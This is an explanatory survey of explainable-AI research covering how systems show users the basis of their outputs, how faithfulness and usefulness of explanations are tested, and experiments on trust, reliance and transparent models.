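# Ways of showing users why a machine learning system gave its output, and whether what is shown is true of the system

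## What can a system show a user about the basis of its output?

A machine learning system learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. Its output may be a loan decision, a diagnosis, a risk score or a page of text. The output alone gives the person who receives it little idea of where it came from, and the rule is often too large to read, since a modern neural network consists of millions or billions of interacting numbers. Designers therefore add displays, a term used here for anything an interface shows a user about the basis or reliability of an output, beyond the output itself. Examples include a list of reasons, a highlighted passage, a percentage and a link to a source. Researchers who build and study displays usually call their field explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability.

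A display can be inaccurate about the system or unhelpful to the reader, and either problem can occur without the other. Readers can learn nothing from a display that is entirely correct, and an invented one can convince them.

### One refusal, six displays

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in her current account, who applies for a loan and is turned down by the bank's system. Real scoring models are far more complex, but suppose the bank's model awards one point for each $1,000 of income, two points for each $1,000 in the account and one point for each year of age, and approves anyone with at least 110 points. She scores 50 + 8 + 32 = 90. The bank could show her any of the following.

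| Display | What the applicant reads | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula | "Income in thousands + 2 × balance in thousands + age. You have 90 points and need 110." | The model's process, for every applicant |
| Feature attribution | "Compared with the average approved applicant: balance −24, income −5, age −3." | The model's process, for this applicant |
| Similar case | "A past customer aged 33, with an income of $49,000 and a balance of $5,000, failed to repay." | The data the model learned from |
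| Counterfactual explanation | "With $14,000 in your account, you would have received the loan." | How the output depends on the applicant's data |
| Confidence figure | "Confidence that you would miss payments: 60%." | The model's certainty |
| Written reason | "Your account balance is too low." | The model's process, in one phrase |

Anyone can redo the sum in the formula when there are three inputs, but almost nobody can use the formula when there are several hundred, even though it is just as true. This is one reason for the shorter displays.

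Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a score for its contribution to the output. Her account balance scores −24 because she has $12,000 less than the average approved applicant in this example, who has $16,000, and each thousand is worth two points. If the bank compared her with some other group, the scores would change even though the model stayed the same. This subtraction gives exact scores for a formula that only adds things up, but a neural network needs a separate method to estimate them.

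The similar case is different because it describes somebody else. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote displays in this style for experiments on loans, insurance and other decisions. In their car insurance sample, a driver called Sarah does not get the cheapest premium and reads about Claire, a former customer of similar age, mileage and night driving who had an accident in the following year. Sarah cannot tell from this which similarities affected her premium.

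Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals, giving the example of an applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have succeeded on £45,000. They said explicitly that such a statement describes how a decision depends on outside facts and does not reveal the model's internal logic. A decision also usually has more than one counterfactual. Our applicant would reach 110 points with $10,000 more in the bank or with $20,000 more income, and someone has to decide which is the "smaller" change. Günther and colleagues add that a formally correct counterfactual can still mislead. The applicant will probably assume that saving more than $14,000 would also work, and that being two years older by the time she has saved it would not hurt her chances. Both assumptions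 are true of the toy formula but may be false of a complicated model, and she would see the same explanation in either case.

US law requires lenders to give a written reason when they refuse credit. *Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as requiring specific reasons even when the lender uses a "black-box" model, one whose workings it cannot readily inspect. But under the official interpretation that the bureau cites in the CFPB's *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

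### One question to a language model

Suppose the applicant now asks a chat assistant whether a US bank may refuse her a loan without giving a reason, and the language model behind it answers that the bank must state its specific reasons. The interface could show a confidence figure with the answer, and she could then ask the model to justify the answer. Language models also allow some displays that the loan system did not have.

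Many current models write out their working before the final answer, in what is known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Here it might contain a note that the question concerns US law, the name of the Act, a doubt about whether the Act covers decisions by algorithm, and a plan to search the web. The model generates its answer from the question and the trace together, so the trace can affect the answer. Although the trace reads like a record of the model's process, it may not contain everything that affected the answer. Some products instead show a reasoning summary, such as "Checked US rules on credit refusals". Even when the summary closely matches the trace, the trace may be a poor guide to how the model produced its answer.

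Source links attach a web page or document to a sentence in the answer. They let the user check the evidence, so the applicant can open the bureau's circular and see whether it supports what she has just read. They do not necessarily show the process that produced the sentence, since a model could write it from what it learned in training and find a matching page later.

An action log lists what the system did, such as running one search, opening three pages and quoting one page. If ordinary software around the model writes the log, the log does not depend on the model's own description of what it did. The log records actions but not the reasons for them. Logs matter most for agents, which are language-model systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages.

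The last form draws on the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than on anything the model writes. Researchers can train a second program to turn those numbers into labels or sentences, such as "consumer law, United States". Such a reading is about the model's process, but another model produces it, so it too may not be true of the system. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that any check on a reading must be able to refute it, because otherwise the reading can pass as an explanation of almost anything.

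### Transparent models and after-the-fact explanation

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on rules that people had written, so a program such as MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could print the rules it had applied. Models that learn from data have no such list to print. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided the responses to this problem into transparency and after-the-fact, or "post-hoc", explanation. A model is transparent if a person can step through the whole calculation, make sense of each part, or at least understand how the training procedure behaves. After-the-fact explanation extracts further information from a finished model, as text, pictures or similar examples, and may not reveal the mechanism at all. Lipton argued that simple kinds of model are not inherently transparent, since a very deep decision tree can be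 harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warned that people who tune explanations to satisfy users may end up with "misleading but plausible explanations". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes how researchers in the following years repeatedly criticised after-the-fact feature scores for not being true of the model. Lipton's example of a text explanation came from a separate generator attached to a game-playing model, whereas a present-day language model can write the answer, the reasoning before it and the justification after it, all equally fluently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such text can be coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

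### "Transparency" means all of these

Lipton gave "transparency" a narrow sense, but few writers keep to it. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature and lists seven definitions as examples, including disclosure of how a company collects data, disclosure of what others would need to reproduce a system's performance, and explanation that helps people understand what the system does. It sorts the work by whether it concerns data, systems or outputs. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) separates insight into how a model makes decisions from insight into how people built it, which covers the intended use, the origin of the data and the team responsible. In robotics, some authors use the word to mean predictability, and *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent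 Robots* (2024) finds no agreed definition. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) uses "source transparency" for the way a conversational system presents its sources.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports on workshops with people outside research at a European university hospital. Of 29 respondents, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important. When asked what would indicate transparency, they most often named the provenance of sources, disclosure that AI was in use, the kind of data involved and the existence of a human review. In a later sorting exercise, the item most often called essential was the ability to request human review (84%), which is a right rather than something the system displays. For the determining factors, documentation of the training data and the model's confidence, the figure was 68% each.

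An experiment on "transparency" has to turn that general aim into something concrete that users can see, which is called its operationalisation. One study may have tested a list of links and another a robot's gestures, so they do not contradict each other if only one finds a benefit.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two qualities that researchers need to keep separate. A display is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces human readers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that a display can be plausible even when it is unfaithful or the model is wrong. Researchers also need to consider whether a display is useful, meaning that it helps a particular person do a particular thing. Wachter and colleagues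 name three such things for a person affected by a decision: understanding the decision, contesting it, and knowing what to change next time.

In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, simply handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be appropriate. The algorithm is as true of the system as any explanation can be, but it would neither persuade nor help most phone customers.

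An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Suppose the bank trains a text generator on letters its loan officers used to write and attaches it to the scoring model. The letters would sound right, but they might blame a low balance because officers often did, even where income had decided the matter. The applicant could then save for two years in vain. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that generators trained on human-written explanations are not guaranteed to produce faithful ones. They think the worst case may be a judge who mistakes a convincing account of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

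An explanation can be useful even when it is neither faithful to the model nor convincing to the user. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis of its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. None of the highlights reflect what the model did, but users perform better with the system because the sensible-looking highlights lead them to accept right outputs and the silly-looking ones lead them to reject wrong outputs.

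The case also shows why better decisions by users cannot prove that a display is faithful, and a faithful display may not lead to better decisions. Some researchers leave faithfulness out on purpose. Binns and colleagues studied whether people found fictional decisions just, and stated that they were not concerned with how faithfully a display conveyed the model's logic. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Because every display simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask how faithful a display is for a particular model, task and set of inputs.

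How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) imagine a single lending system and choose a different explanation for each reader. The loan officer checking a recommendation sees similar past customers, the refused applicant sees factors to change, and the bank executive sees a simplified model that approximates the full one. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) similarly argues that "your credit score was similar to Person B's" might help an engineer but is of little value to the person refused. Even the same feature scores may need to be presented differently, and Lucic and colleagues suggest a simple ranking for an end user and detailed plots for an engineer.

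### Trust and reliance

Designers often treat what people feel and what they do as one thing when they say that a display should build trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) separates the two. It uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. Researchers can ask about trust in a questionnaire, but they have to observe reliance, for example by measuring how far a person moves an initial price estimate towards the machine's.

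Confusing the two has made results hard to compare. Scharowski and colleagues describe two 2019 studies that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction about whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that certain displays increased "trust". The other surveyed people about an algorithm for university admissions and found that the display had no effect on "trust". The studies measured different things, and they also differed in many other ways.

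People's trust in a system doesn't always match their reliance on it. They may claim to trust a system and then not use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that they may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting a right one, so more reliance is not in itself better. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance based on the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. A loan officer who accepts all of 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, makes 90 good decisions without using that ability. A display that only made her more willing to accept recommendations would not help her reject the ten wrong ones.

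## How do researchers test whether a display is faithful and whether it helps?

Nobody can read a neural network's reasoning directly and compare a display with it, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use by 2020 and found that researchers kept inventing their own tests and often mixed human opinion into them. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They also rejected scoring a display by its overlap with words that human annotators marked as important, because annotators mark what ought to matter, and a model that makes a mistake may have relied on something else.

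Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and they objected to researchers declaring a whole method unfaithful after finding some inputs on which it gave a false picture. A determined critic can do this to any display that simplifies. From a graded result, a bank might instead learn that it can depend on a display for ordinary applicants but not for unusual ones. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact measure for others to work out.

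Researchers now mostly test a display by changing the input, changing the model, planting a known cause of the output, or checking whether the display lets someone predict what the model will do.

### Changing the input

If a display highlights the words that a model relied on, deleting those words should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into two scores in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for comparing explanation methods. Both scores use p, the probability that the model assigns to its original answer.

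comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and gives "A slow start but a wonderful ending" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The display highlights "wonderful". Without that word the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With "wonderful" alone it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score but a low sufficiency score, since a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted words alone almost reproduce the output. If the display had highlighted "ending" instead, comprehensiveness might have been 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and sufficiency 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, which are both bad scores.

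The two scores can also disagree. In "a wonderful, moving ending", either adjective might be enough for a positive label, so deleting "wonderful" would barely change the output even though the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, but they do not endorse that assumption.

Many methods score every word rather than highlighting a few. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They also ran the procedure with random scores, because some outputs change a lot no matter which words are removed. On film reviews, random scores had an average comprehensiveness of 0.058. Attention weights, which the network computes when it combines information from different words, reached 0.129. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the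 model's outputs on many altered copies of the text, reached 0.187. Attention weights matched the words that people had marked better than LIME's scores did, so ranking the two methods by human agreement would have favored the one with worse comprehensiveness. The deletion test may favor LIME, though, because LIME also works by deleting words.

The main weakness of these tests is that a text with words removed is unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. A model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests a highlight by replacing the word with a blank marker. Because the marker never appeared in the training data, the model's output for it depends largely on the random numbers that training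 started from and on settings the designer chose. The score is calculated from that output, so two copies of the model could give the same output for every real word and still get different scores.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on edited inputs, but this tests a different model from the one being explained. Hase and colleagues instead added heavily blanked-out copies of the texts to the original training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. A developer can plan for this before training, but an outsider can't use it to check a finished model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise defines faithfulness to require that the model has trained on the kind of edits being tested, and that scores predict the effect of those edits to within a stated tolerance.

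Strange inputs also make the scores easy to inflate. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or its explanations on ordinary texts. A good score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if the developer knew about the test in advance.

Some researchers use a gentler edit, blanking out words at random but keeping high-scoring words more often. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this test is also flawed, because a method can look better simply by giving higher scores, which leave the model more to read. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about four fifths of the text, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about a fifth. Huang and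 Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share. This makes the comparison fairer, although the model still receives damaged text.

Removing the source sentences that a display picks out may barely change a text generator's output, because the model can write something plausible from what it learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) encountered this difficulty when it adapted the two scores to generated text. Researchers can also edit a language model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the tests in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, corrupting the reasoning should change the answer, but paraphrasing it should not.

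### Changing the model or planting a cause

An explanation of a model should depend on the model, so the simplest check is to scramble the model's learned numbers and see whether the highlights change. A subtler test compares two models that give the same outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe work in which researchers trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while producing different explanations. This result counts against the explanation method only if models with the same outputs must reach them in the same way, which is doubtful. If a bank's high-income customers also have high balances, a model that uses income and a model that uses balance could approve the same people, but faithful displays for the two models ought to differ.

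Researchers can plant a cause in a system so that they know at least one thing the display should show. They could train a loan model on altered records in which one postcode always leads to refusal, then check whether the display includes the postcode. With a language model, they can add a hint to the question and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Passing this test is little evidence that the display would reveal any other cause. The result can also depend on what the researchers count as acknowledging the hint, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* leaves hint tests out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that such tests become less informative as models improve, because once hints stop changing a model's answers, its reasoning has no influence from them to disclose.

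In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four language models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps or reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen. They labelled 185 of the 790 traces with right answers as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers as faithful. Their final labels agreed closely, but they were judging from the text, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. A model may have computed a step it did not write down, and a tidy trace may leave out what determined the answer, so it seems safer to treat these labels as a record of how the reasoning looks to experts.

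### Predicting the model

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do in a new case, which researchers call simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with 32 students and two kinds of model, one for film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one test, students studied explained examples and then predicted the output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input, its output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. Before each test, students made the same predictions without explanations as a baseline.

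Small design choices can ruin such a test. If students must predict the model's output on the same case that the explanation covers, the explanation may reveal the answer. LIME's does, because it includes an estimate of the model's output. If the model is nearly always right, students can do well by solving the task themselves and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested students on separate or edited cases, and chose the data so that the model was wrong half the time.

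Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped in any test. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data but by only 1 on film reviews. Showing a similar past example raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the edited inputs. The margins of error were about 9 points, so the study could have missed real benefits from the other three.

More recent studies often use language models as the predictors. Mayne and colleagues gave five models a case such as a patient's profile, together with another model's diagnosis. The five then predicted what that model would say about a similar patient from the same dataset, who differed in at most two respects. They did this without the model's explanation and again with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

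normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy goes from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 language models, Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information that an outsider could not have guessed. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

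These results come from yes-or-no questions about short profiles and scenarios, and may not carry over to open-ended questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that two models' ordinary explanations did not help predictors. After training to explain themselves, the models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, and these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

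People may gain much less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. The change in accuracy also depended on the choice of follow-up question, ranging from a 2-point loss to a 6-point gain.

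Even a large gain in how accurately people predict a model's decisions would not show that an explanation is faithful. If low balances and low incomes usually go together, a letter that gives a low balance as the reason will help people predict a bank's decisions well, even if the model uses only income.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Most users are trying to make a decision, not predict a model's output. A display helps them if it reduces overreliance (accepting wrong advice) without a matching rise in underreliance (rejecting right advice). One simple measure of how well a person tells right advice from wrong is the share of right advice they accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept.

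Suppose a loan officer receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Whenever she rejects a wrong one, she makes the right decision.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 56 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 66 | 20 points |
| Display A | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 78 | 20 points |
| Display B | 60 (75%) | 4 (20%) | 76 | 55 points |
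| Accepting everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 80 | 0 points |

Display A makes her 20 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. She accepts 16 more right recommendations and four more wrong ones, so she makes 12 more right decisions. She is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and a badge reading "trusted by experts" might have had the same effect. Display B makes her far better at telling them apart, but if a study measured only accuracy, B would rank below A, and both would rank below accepting every recommendation.

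The ranking depends on the model's accuracy. If only 40 of the 100 recommendations were right, and she accepted the same percentages of right and wrong ones, display A would reduce her right decisions from 58 to 54 and display B would raise them to 78. An equal increase in acceptance of right and wrong recommendations improves her accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time. To do better than the model alone, the officer must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones.

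Several common measures of reliance don't account for whether the advice was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two. The switch fraction is how often people switch to the AI's answer, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it. Someone who values a house at €200,000, sees an AI estimate of €300,000 and settles on €250,000 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5 whatever the house is actually worth.

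*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that takes correctness into account. Participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. A display that merely encourages acceptance should raise the first rate and lower the second. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review had people decide in steps like these. However, committing to an answer first may make people more careful, so the results may not apply to a product that shows its advice immediately.

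### Why ratings cannot replace behaviour

Asking people which display they trust or like can be misleading, although it is much easier than testing whether a display helps them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Participants had advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One display listed the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised, and the other showed four similar meals. Participants preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but they caught the AI's errors more often with the similar meals.

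In a separate experiment, participants predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own, and this time they preferred and trusted the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues think that people have to study the display to predict the AI's decision but can skip it when making their own. This is also a reason not to treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness, since a display may help an attentive person predict the model without helping someone who is busy making a decision.

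In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the system's reasons. The ratings had no detectable relation to whether the students then correctly predicted the model's output. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The students gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not clearly improve their predictions. Ratings still matter for a product that people are free to ignore, since they may indicate whether anyone will look at the display.

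### Language models as participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trained a separate model for each type of explanation to predict the original model's output, and used its accuracy to estimate how useful the explanation would be to people. But a trained model might use patterns that no human reader would notice.

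In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published human studies and prompted 14 language models to play the participants. The tasks were improving a classifier, learning a rule, deciding with AI advice, rating plans for getting a loan, and saying how likely one was to see a recommended film. The researchers did not expect the raw scores to match, so they checked whether the models put the displays in the same order as people had. Their measure is 1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. The average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

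This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three items has a 50% chance of scoring 0.5 or better. Some of the human differences were also small. In the learning study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% under the three conditions, so the "correct" order may itself be uncertain. The loan-plan figure measures whether models, like people, were less willing to follow costlier plans, but it doesn't compare the models with people's own ratings. The film task is better evidence because it had six conditions, and the average there was 0.76. On the task of improving a classifier, the average was 0.57, and two Claude models scored −0.5.

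The advice task's baseline had no AI advice, so comparing against it cannot separate the effect of a display from the effect of the advice. The task was also scored by accuracy, which can reward accepting all the advice. In a second version, where participants guessed a person's profession from a short biography, the language models did so well without advice that it could hardly improve their results, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of the main analysis. This problem will probably become more common as models improve. A model that can already do the task has little need for advice, so it is a poor stand-in for a person who might rely on advice too much.

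Hong and Roth's comparison gives less support for replacing people with language models. They also gave their prediction task to two language models. With explanations, the models' accuracy rose by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for people. A model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on questions both had answered. Kenny and colleagues themselves recommend using such simulations to supplement user studies, for example by shortening a list of candidate displays before testing them on people.

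## Does it help to show people how the whole model works?

Some models are small enough to show in full. A linear formula, a short list of rules or a set of curves can fit on one screen, and a reader who follows it gets exactly the model's output. The display is therefore faithful to the model, but it is an open question whether seeing the whole model helps people use it better.

### Pricing a flat

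Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with a formula for the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a flat with two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet, the formula gives 700,000 + 1,240,000 − 260,000 = $1,680,000, close to the $1.7 million the flat sold for. But the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the flat is. For a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives $1,516,000, which is far too high.

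In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated prices with the help of a model. The researchers preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting data. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models used the same multipliers for bathrooms and floor area, and the researchers picked ordinary flats for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw all eight features of each flat, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

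After ten practice flats, participants saw twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first ten were ordinary flats, with these average results:

| | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | |
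| Gap between own estimate and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | |
| Error in own estimate of the price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model's output, while those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at it. The researchers expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. The model was off by about $180,000 on average for these flats, so every group would have done better by copying its predictions.

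The last two flats were unusual, and the model overpriced both. For the 726-square-foot flat with three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The other was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 although the two-feature formula put it at $1.19 million. On that flat, people who saw a formula made larger errors than people whose model was hidden, and people with no model did best. The researchers had expected a visible formula to help people catch mistakes. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median, and got similar results.

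In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. They moved about as far towards the model's price with the visible two-feature formula (an average weight of advice of 0.64) as with the hidden eight-feature one (0.60). This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who did not.

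Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. In the earlier experiments, the extra numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. People who could work out the model's inflated price also had that price in front of them when they made their own estimate, and may have kept their estimate close to it. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each flat without the extra numbers, and they had their own earlier estimate in front of them instead of the model's price.

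The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction and gave half the participants a warning when a flat was unusual. All of them had the two-feature model. Their average estimates for two invented flats, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, were:

| | Model's price | Formula visible, no warning | Formula hidden, no warning | Formula visible, warning | Formula hidden, warning |
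|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

People who saw the formula still did worse than people who didn't, even when neither group had guessed the model's price first. This supports the distraction explanation, though nobody measured where participants were looking. With the warning, the remaining differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance. For people who saw the formula, the warning helped more than hiding the formula would have.

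The participants were laypeople in a single short session, paid a fixed fee however accurate they were. Anyone could also notice the model's mistakes from the description of the flat, without knowing the formula. A formula may be more useful for finding faults that the individual case doesn't reveal. The researchers themselves could see from the multipliers that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they invented flats to exploit this.

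### Disclosing a little or a lot

The poor results with the eight-feature formula suggest that there is a right amount of detail. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) looked for that amount in a harder task in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*. Their language model turned questions such as "Return the name of the airport with code 'AKO'" into SQL, a database query language, and ran the queries. The 97 participants, students with no programming background, judged whether each of 30 results was right. The model had got 17 right.

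One group saw only the model's confidence. A second also saw which words of the question had mattered most, according to a feature attribution method. The third saw all this plus a plain-English account of each step of the query, with a confidence figure and highlighted words for each step. This account explained the full query but not the model that wrote it, so the study is more about the amount of detail than about seeing a whole model.

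| | Confidence only | With highlighted words | With every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 69% | 69% | 73% |
| Wrong results accepted | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| All judgements that were correct | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| Time per question | 17 seconds | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |

The group shown the most detail accepted about four percentage points more of the right results and four points more of the wrong ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. It also took twice as long. Accepting everything would have scored 57%, so the displays didn't help any of the groups much.

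Rai and colleagues nevertheless favour the middle level of detail. The group that saw it became more accurate during the session and lost the least trust in the system, while the other two groups became less accurate. But these are trends in groups of 30 to 35 people, and the middle group's overall accuracy was, if anything, the lowest. The study provides stronger evidence that more detail can encourage acceptance than that a medium amount is best.

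### When data scientists read the curves

People who build models have more time and training than the participants in these experiments, and a different reason to look inside. One kind of model designed for them to read is the generalised additive model (GAM), which replaces each multiplier in a linear formula with a curve:

score = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

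The reader finds a person's age on the first curve, reads off its contribution, does the same for the other features and adds everything up. For a yes-or-no output, the model then converts the total into a probability. With a curve, unlike a multiplier, each extra unit of a feature can add a different amount. In a GAM for flats, the second bathroom could add less than the first, and the third could add nothing. But a basic GAM couldn't make a third bathroom valuable in a large flat and worthless in a small one, since that depends on two features at once. Designers can add terms for pairs of features, but this gives the reader more charts to read.

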